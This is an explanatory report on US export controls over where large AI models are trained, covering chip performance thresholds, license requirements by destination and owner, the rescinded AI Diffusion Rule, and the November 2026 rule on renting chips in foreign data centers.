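# Government Control over Where AI Models Are Trained: Export Rules on Chips, Model Weights and Access, and the Munitions Debate

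## What a training run needs and which laws reach it

Governments that want to influence where large artificial intelligence (AI) models are trained, and by whom, have relied mainly on export law, which governs what goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. The United States has used export law for this purpose more than any other country, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and US law still applies to those chips abroad. It has widened its controls on such chips, unevenly, since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added controls on some trained models in a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in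 November 2026, in the same rule that extended export controls to rented chips. Whether the government should go further and regulate the most capable models like arms remains in dispute.

### What goes into a run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns. A large model has many billions of weights, which start out random. The developer's software gives the model a piece of text with the continuation hidden, compares the model's guess with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this step over an enormous body of text, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Later stages adjust the weights further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. The final weights are stored in a file. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to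 Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote that this file and the model's architecture (the fixed plan of calculations that uses the weights) together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and enough chips, can run the model without its developer.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing power, performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete the run, and 100,000 of them would need about two months.

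That estimate is best treated as a minimum for the largest run to date. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest run in Epoch's data in September 2026, but larger runs have probably taken place since its release. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models, those among the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If Grok 4 was on that trend, a comparable run in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Developers seldom publish these figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has trained a model on that scale. Epoch labels its estimates by confidence and marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as "speculative". It derived its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the company's remarks about cost.

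The number of very large runs is growing too. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If current trends continue, Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule that covered runs above a fixed size would therefore apply to a handful of companies in its first year and many more a few years later.

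The chips need a building that can power and cool them, and these buildings have become very large. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, about 1.1 gigawatts of electrical capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. By November 6, 2026, Epoch's *Our latest work* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center. The same entry put Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese-designed chips, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

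A training run costs far less than the site that hosts it. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, roughly a thousandth of the price of the New Carlisle site. This comparison somewhat understates what a run can cost, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably used less than a tenth of Grok 4's computing, and remarks of this kind usually leave out salaries and failed experiments. Still, a company that could never finance such a building can often afford to use part of one for a few months. The remaining input is the engineers who supervise the run, and they can work elsewhere.

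### Why a run can sit apart from its owner

A developer does not need to own the chips it trains on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from the power it owns, since some leading developers rent most of theirs from other companies. By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Several of them rent it out.

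A developer's engineers can use rented chips over a network. They log in, upload their program and data, start the computation and monitor it remotely. When it ends, they can copy the weights wherever they like, since even a very large model fits on a few hard disks. A company in Beijing could train a model in Malaysia and install it on servers in Brazil. The owner, the computation and the product would then be in three jurisdictions, and the American supplier of the chips might never have dealt with the company in Beijing.

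The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of top importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened controls on chip sales to China in the early 2020s. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy those chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in these four countries. The trade pattern alone does not show how much of the capacity served Chinese customers, because data centers in the region have other tenants and, the article suggests, smugglers probably took some of the chips into China.

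### The vocabulary of US export law

The US agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), it administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which chiefly govern civilian goods with military uses. The State Department controls arms exports under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Items under the State Department's exclusive control fall outside the EAR.

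An exporter first has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the phrase to everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled US parts or software. The permitted share is usually 25 percent of the item's value, but 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations and zero for some sensitive goods.

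Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods that contain nothing American but are the direct product of US technology or software. The rule matters a great deal for AI chips because the factories that make the most advanced ones are mostly in Taiwan and depend on American machines and design software. Morrison Foerster stress that the November 2026 rule deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which applies worldwide.

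Not every item subject to the EAR needs a license. To find out whether one does, the exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are ECCN 3A090 and computers containing them are 4A090. These classifications depend largely on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and most can be exported without a license. The EAR does not cover software and information that the owner has published. This exclusion matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

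"Export" has a broader meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so electronic transmissions count as well as physical shipments. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export to that person's home country. An American laboratory may therefore need a license to show controlled technology to an engineer on a work visa. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Shipping an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and handing it over within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Both can require a license, just as the original export can.

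Whether an export needs a license can depend on the item, its destination and the recipient's nationality. Much of the law on AI chips depends on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS applies its chip controls to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even when the chips go somewhere else. This report calls them restricted-country companies.

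An end-use control requires a license because of how an item will be used, whatever its destination. It generally applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability that the use will occur. BIS can also require a single company to get a license by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without public rulemaking.

A license requirement's practical effect depends on the review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. Applicants can expect refusal under a presumption of denial, and officials weigh each application on its facts under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can turn a near-ban into a negotiable permission without changing the requirement itself, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did for some chips bound for China and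 Macau.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The text, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter earlier regulations, so BIS's newest provisions refer to "SI semiconductors" and its older ones to AI, with no difference in meaning. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the new term currently has the definition that an existing statute gives to artificial intelligence. The order also asked for a proposed new statutory definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, it could change what laws that use the old term cover.

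### Which layer of law attaches to which part

US rules regulate what a training run needs or produces, but none bans the run itself. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to "undermine" the ability of restricted-country companies to train advanced models on US chips, but the rule does this by requiring a license for the chips. A Chinese company that trained a frontier model in China, on chips the EAR did not cover, would need no US permission for the run. The table shows where the law applies.

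| Part of the run | Event that can require a license | Position in US law, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipping AI chips, or computers containing them, to certain countries or to restricted-country companies anywhere | License requirements in force, by destination and by the owner's headquarters |
| Rented chips | Supplying chips to a foreign data center, or using them there, to give restricted-country companies a large volume of computing power | End-use control in force since November 19, 2026 |
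| Site | None for the building itself; only the arrival of chips from abroad | No separate export rule; chip licenses and their conditions influence the choice of site |
| Weights | Sending weights abroad, or releasing them to a foreign person in the United States | No specific ECCN since BIS removed 4E091; general rules on technology may apply |
| Access to the running model | Answering prompts from foreign users | No general rule; one developer, Anthropic, received an is-informed letter in June 2026 |

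The site row understates how much the law affects location. Chips that an American company installs in Ohio are not exports, but the same chips may need a license if the company installs them in Abu Dhabi, so the chip rules already favor some locations over others. They can also favor particular owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

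The law is clearest for chips, because a chip is a physical object with an ECCN and a shipping address. It is less certain for the items further down the table, because the EAR regulate commodities, software and technology, and renting out a computer or answering a question looks more like a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", as the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The November rule departs from that advice for restricted-country companies above a threshold that VOA equates with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly authorizes all of the rule.

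Export rules fit the sharing of a model's weights better than they fit letting someone use the model. Someone who receives the weights receives the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving a person access to them is probably a release in the legal sense. A user who types a prompt gets only an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as an export.

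## Export licenses for AI chips, by destination and by owner

Whether a shipment of AI chips needs a US license depends on the chip's performance, its destination and who owns the company receiving it. BIS began in October 2022 with a performance limit on chips going to China. In October 2023 it tightened the limit, extended the license requirement to more countries and added the ownership test.

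### Measuring the chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS multiplies by bits because AI chips can trade precision for speed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can usually perform about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 16,000 in both cases, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

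That is roughly the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as powerful. VOA equated 12 million TPP with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, or around 36,000 TPP each.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the chip entry on the Commerce Control List. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The 2022 rule had a second condition on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore slow the connection, keep the computing power and sell the chip to China without a license, as Nvidia did with the H800, a version of the H100. BIS later found that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones, according to the history in its rule for chip manufacturers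 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The October 2023 revision dropped the bandwidth condition. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined power. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each, for example, would match one H200, but each would stay under the 4,800 limit. Under the revision, 3A090.a also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If each of the four chips had an area of 200 square millimeters, its density would be 20, so it would be covered.

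The same revision created 3A090.b for less powerful chips that are still "suitable for training large-scale AI systems", according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023). Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, whose TPP of just under 2,400 kept it below the new limits.

A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not know whether a finished product will exceed these limits, because the customer can hire another firm to package several pieces of silicon together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but by January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. It therefore required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips fall under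 3A090.a. Foundries can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers with a location or ultimate parent in certain countries, including China and Malaysia. The rule will also affect some American partners, such as Israel, whose designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that companies from many allied countries can claim. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved individually.

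A controlled chip also stays controlled inside a larger product. If a foreign factory makes a server containing a 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR, the server needs the same licenses as the chip would.

### Where the chip is going

The 2022 rule required licenses for chips going to China. A Chinese buyer could still look for chips in a third country, so the October 2023 rule extended the requirement to the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It exempted countries that are also in the close-partner groups A:5 and A:6. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. Mondaq's list of the countries covered in 2023 includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Egypt and Kazakhstan.

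BIS reviewed license applications for exports to Macau and D:5 countries under a presumption of denial, and most applications for the other groups under a presumption of approval. A Saudi company could therefore expect approval, but only after US officials had seen who was buying the chips and how many. Exports to countries outside these groups did not go through this review, so a locally owned data center in Malaysia or Brazil could import as many H100s as Nvidia would sell it.

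### Who owns the recipient

The 2023 rule also required a license to send controlled chips to a company from a restricted country, wherever in the world the chips were going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt thus needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse, for chips that a German company in the same city could import freely.

Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a law firm's commentary on amendments from 2024, notes that BIS had still not explained how to determine where a company is headquartered. The answer is usually obvious for a multinational bank, but less obvious for a startup with its legal seat in Singapore, founders in Singapore and China, and most of its engineers in Shenzhen. Companies have good reason to organize themselves that way if it gets them chips.

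It was also unclear whether the rules covered chips that a Chinese company pays for or uses but does not own. The regulation refers to exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, which many companies took to mean shipments that such an entity would receive. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble to the November 2026 rule says that the control "is not, and has never been" so narrow. BIS reads it to also cover cases where a restricted-country company directly or indirectly buys the chips, or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. On this reading, a Malaysian-owned data center built mainly for one Chinese customer needed a license for its chips all along, and BIS has told companies in that position to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The separate control on rented computing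 power, also new in November 2026, applies whether or not BIS is right.

On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole through which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have obtained Blackwell chips. At a House hearing on July 14, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why the guidance let those companies keep chips they had obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered that companies without a license should report themselves. Huizenga called the answer unacceptable.

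The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict companies by name. US suppliers need a license to send goods, software or technology to a company on its Entity List, and BIS will probably refuse it. Alongside its chip rules, BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to the list in October 2023 and another 16 entities, 14 in China and two in Singapore, in January 2025. It has been much less active lately. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said at the July hearing that the department had listed no Chinese company since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Two people told Reuters that the department had held off listing DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

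### The AI Diffusion Rule

None of these tests limited how much computing power an acceptable country could accumulate. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have set such limits, and it remains the most direct American attempt to decide where large AI models are trained. Its stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to ensure that countries and companies willing to accept security measures could get the large groups of chips needed for training, while keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors.

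The rule required a license to export 3A090.a chips, and computers containing them, to any country, then relaxed that requirement by tier. Companies from a first tier of close allies could obtain chips under a license exception. Countries under a US arms embargo remained closed to these exports. Most countries were in a middle tier, and each had a limit on the total computing power it could import over several years. BIS set the limits in TPP, so a country could use its allowance on fewer new chips or more old ones. Small orders had a separate exception. A company that wanted to build a large data center in the middle tier could apply for advance approval as a "validated end user", which came with security conditions.

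Large US cloud companies could also get approval to build in many countries at once. In return, they had to keep set shares of their AI computing power in the United States and in first-tier countries, and could place only a limited share in any one middle-tier country. This condition went further than an ordinary export license, because a cloud company that wanted more capacity in the Gulf might first have had to build more in Virginia or Finland, even if customers and cheap electricity were in the Gulf.

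Industry and foreign governments protested, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The ceilings threatened chipmakers' sales in most of the world's countries and made it difficult for middle-tier governments to plan national computing programs that depended on American suppliers. The middle tier included countries with close ties to Washington, such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to second-tier status. Kessler still held this view in July 2026, when he told the House committee that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem and that he did not think it was "worth replacing".

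The case for ceilings was that diversion is hardest to catch in countries that are friendly to the United States and import many chips. A ceiling limits how many chips can leak from such a country even when inspectors miss individual shipments. The administration partly returned to this concern in November 2026, when it singled out five countries for diversion risk. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier.

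For the eighteen months in between, BIS neither enforced nor repealed the rule, and companies could not be sure whether parts that codified older BIS guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the ceilings and the related license exceptions, along with a control on some model weights. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS kept one of the exceptions, for chip manufacturing.

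### License requirements since November 2026

The new rule restores the older license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This raises the number of countries where the destination alone triggers a license requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS says the five added countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

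BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review, it will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Because the last two factors concern the host government more than the buyer, BIS could refuse a Malaysian company with a clean record if the agency is unhappy with Malaysian customs. This gives the Malaysian government a reason to cooperate.

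The license requirement does not apply if the ultimate recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead file a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month, which identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for a BIS license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The reports give BIS a monthly record of the chips American companies install in the region. The exclusion also gives customers who need chips quickly a reason to rent them from an American company.

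Until July 2026, the United Arab Emirates belonged to Group D:4, so its chip imports needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced an upgrade, citing the country's status as a Major Defense Partner. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS moved the country to A:5, the group of close partners, and named companies there that could receive advanced chips without a license. Members of A:5 are normally exempt from the chip license requirement, but BIS still requires a license for most shipments to the UAE, under a presumption of approval, unless the recipient and every end user are on the preapproved list.

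| Destination or recipient | License required? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China (including Hong Kong), Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for H200-class chips going to China or Macau |
| Restricted-country company located anywhere else | Yes | As for a shipment to the company's home country |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries | Yes, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 | Presumption of approval |
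| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the recipient and all end users are preapproved | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or end user has a US headquarters or parent and the exporter reports monthly | Case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and Japan | Not because of the destination | Does not apply |

A shipment that needs no license under this table may still need one if the chips are going to a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

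BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS cited its powers under ECRA. The agency is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details could change. Chips already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The United States has applied its presumption of denial for China less strictly since 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to need no license, but the Trump administration required one in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume. In August Trump said Nvidia would pay the U.S. government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then told companies to stop buying the chip because of security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in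 limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped production, with about 700,000 chips intended for China sitting idle.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 for a 25 percent fee. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which fits their TPP ratings of about 16,000 and 2,400. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government collects the fee as an import duty when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports.

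Officials hoped that access to the H200 would slow Chinese customers' move to domestic chips, while the newer Blackwell chips remained unavailable to them. Critics considered this a poor trade. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China.

In January 2026 BIS put the policy into a regulation that moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarizes the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers. The Federal Register text also requires buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users, and it limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. This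 limit tightens as a chip ages. American customers have been moving to Blackwell, and every two fewer H200s they buy lower the limit for China and Macau by one.

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese clients that it aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, subject to government approval. It expected initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips. By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. On July 14 Kessler told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports". He did not give a figure in public, though the department had sent Congress a confidential list of applications.

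Beijing was holding back Nvidia's H200 chips through its own import approvals, to reduce dependence on American technology and protect demand for Chinese processors. BIS does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US-licensed allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, so a company that wanted its full allowance would have to use much of it in data centers abroad.

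By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import*. That is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates for the New Carlisle site. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be $4,000 a chip if it covered the whole stockpile. An eight-chip H200 server was selling for about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe. The volume limit is another reason to doubt the figure, since exporting 600,000 H200s would require 1.2 million shipments for use in the United States.

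Far fewer chips have reached the mainland. One of CNA's sources says that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. Running at their maximum speed, 10,000 H200s would need more than a year and a half to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company was "no longer shipping" the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Chinese companies are meanwhile buying less powerful Nvidia products that US export rules allow without special permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA. That sum is more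 than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter before the halt.

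## Licenses for renting chips in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could try to rent them in another country, and BIS's advice seemed to permit this. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the advice to a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly concluded that an American company could let foreigners run a program on its server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

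### How renting escaped the chip controls

BIS formed this view years before anyone trained a large language model, and the chip controls made it much more important. Since late 2023, a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary has needed a license to buy an H100. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers. But the same subsidiary could apparently rent an H100 from a nearby Malaysian-owned data center without a license. Washington also came to accept some offshore use. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly had to keep most of their licensed H200s outside mainland China.

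BIS did little to close the gap in 2025. In May it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and said it would not enforce the rule's restrictions on AI models, which according to National Law Review would have limited rented computing services into China. Its guidance that month advised chip exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The January 2026 rule on the H200 required buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users, but it covered only the chips sold under that policy. By February 2026, officials expected data centers to vet their customers in exchange for access to controlled hardware, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), which described data centers as being on "the front lines of national security laws". An operator in Johor might therefore investigate a tenant thoroughly, find that it was a Chinese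 AI developer, and still have no clear rule requiring it to refuse.

In Congress, supporters of tighter controls proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over cloud access to AI chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by Introl, a company that sells data center services. BIS had lobbied for it, according to WilmerHale, but the bill had not become law when the administration issued its own rule in November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

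### What triggers a license

The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section is meant to restrict a service, and it does so by requiring a license for the hardware that provides the service. For example, a manufacturer normally needs no license to ship Nvidia servers to a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka. Under section 744.24 it needs one if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data center provides or will provide restricted-country companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". "Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in export law, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

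The control covers advanced AI chips (3A090), computers containing them (4A090), similar products classified elsewhere on the control list, and the associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c). It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, and no license exceptions are available. BIS decides applications case by case, so it can approve a large rental. A Chinese company trying to buy the newest chips outright would face a stricter standard, a presumption of denial. ByteDance's reported allowance of up to 100,000 H200s, about 130 times the threshold, suggests how much BIS is able to license.

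Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The threshold applies to the capacity that restricted-country companies can use, regardless of the data center's total size. If the Osaka site had 50,000 H100s and rented 500 of them to a company from Shanghai, it would stay under the threshold.

Law firms describe the count differently. WilmerHale adds up the access of all companies within the rule's scope, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to a single company. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 500 H100s in Osaka, the site would exceed the limit by WilmerHale's count but not by Katten's. The rule's preamble does not settle this, because it uses "an entity" in one sentence and "companies" in others. A cautious operator will add up the access of all its restricted customers.

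BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips. National Law Review did, using the manufacturers' performance claims:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
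| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

These are small installations by industry standards. At the New Carlisle site's ratio of power to computing, 758 H100s would draw a little over one megawatt, so BIS's earlier figure of 10 megawatts represented about eight times as much computing power. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. That limit is not directly comparable to the new threshold, because it counted chips shipped to a customer in a year, while section 744.24 counts capacity that restricted-country companies can use, with no time limit.

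Section 744.24 treats a data center that Microsoft or Amazon runs in Osaka the same as a Japanese one, although American ownership does help an operator under the separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The section does not cover data centers in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. As National Law Review reads the text, a Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Virginia without triggering this control, though other US restrictions may apply to particular customers. Treating the two locations differently makes some sense, because American authorities can inspect a site in Virginia and order it to stop far more easily than one in Johor. But the rule's purpose, according to its preamble, is to undermine restricted-country companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and they could train equally well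 on a cluster in Virginia.

### What a company can train below the threshold

Dividing TPP by 16 gives the speed, in trillions of operations a second, on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. Twelve million TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. No large run reaches that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent of the rated speed, the chips would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a 100-day run would use about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

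That is roughly half a percent of the computation Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips would take about ten and a half years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than fifty. Some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers, which would double the speed for the same TPP, but 10²⁶ operations would still take over five years. So a company that stays below the threshold at one site cannot train a model close in size to the largest ones in a useful time.

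A company below the threshold can still do a good deal. If the computing used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations was about the size of a frontier run in the spring of 2022. Developers have since learned to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a run of that size should produce a much stronger model today. The company can also adapt an open-weight model, which takes far less computing than training from scratch, or use the chips to answer its customers' questions. The threshold limits a company's computing capacity regardless of how the company uses it.

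The limit applies to one data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Large cloud companies run their sites in much this way, so small rentals to Chinese customers in Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo could together exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the capacity that serves customers from restricted countries separate.

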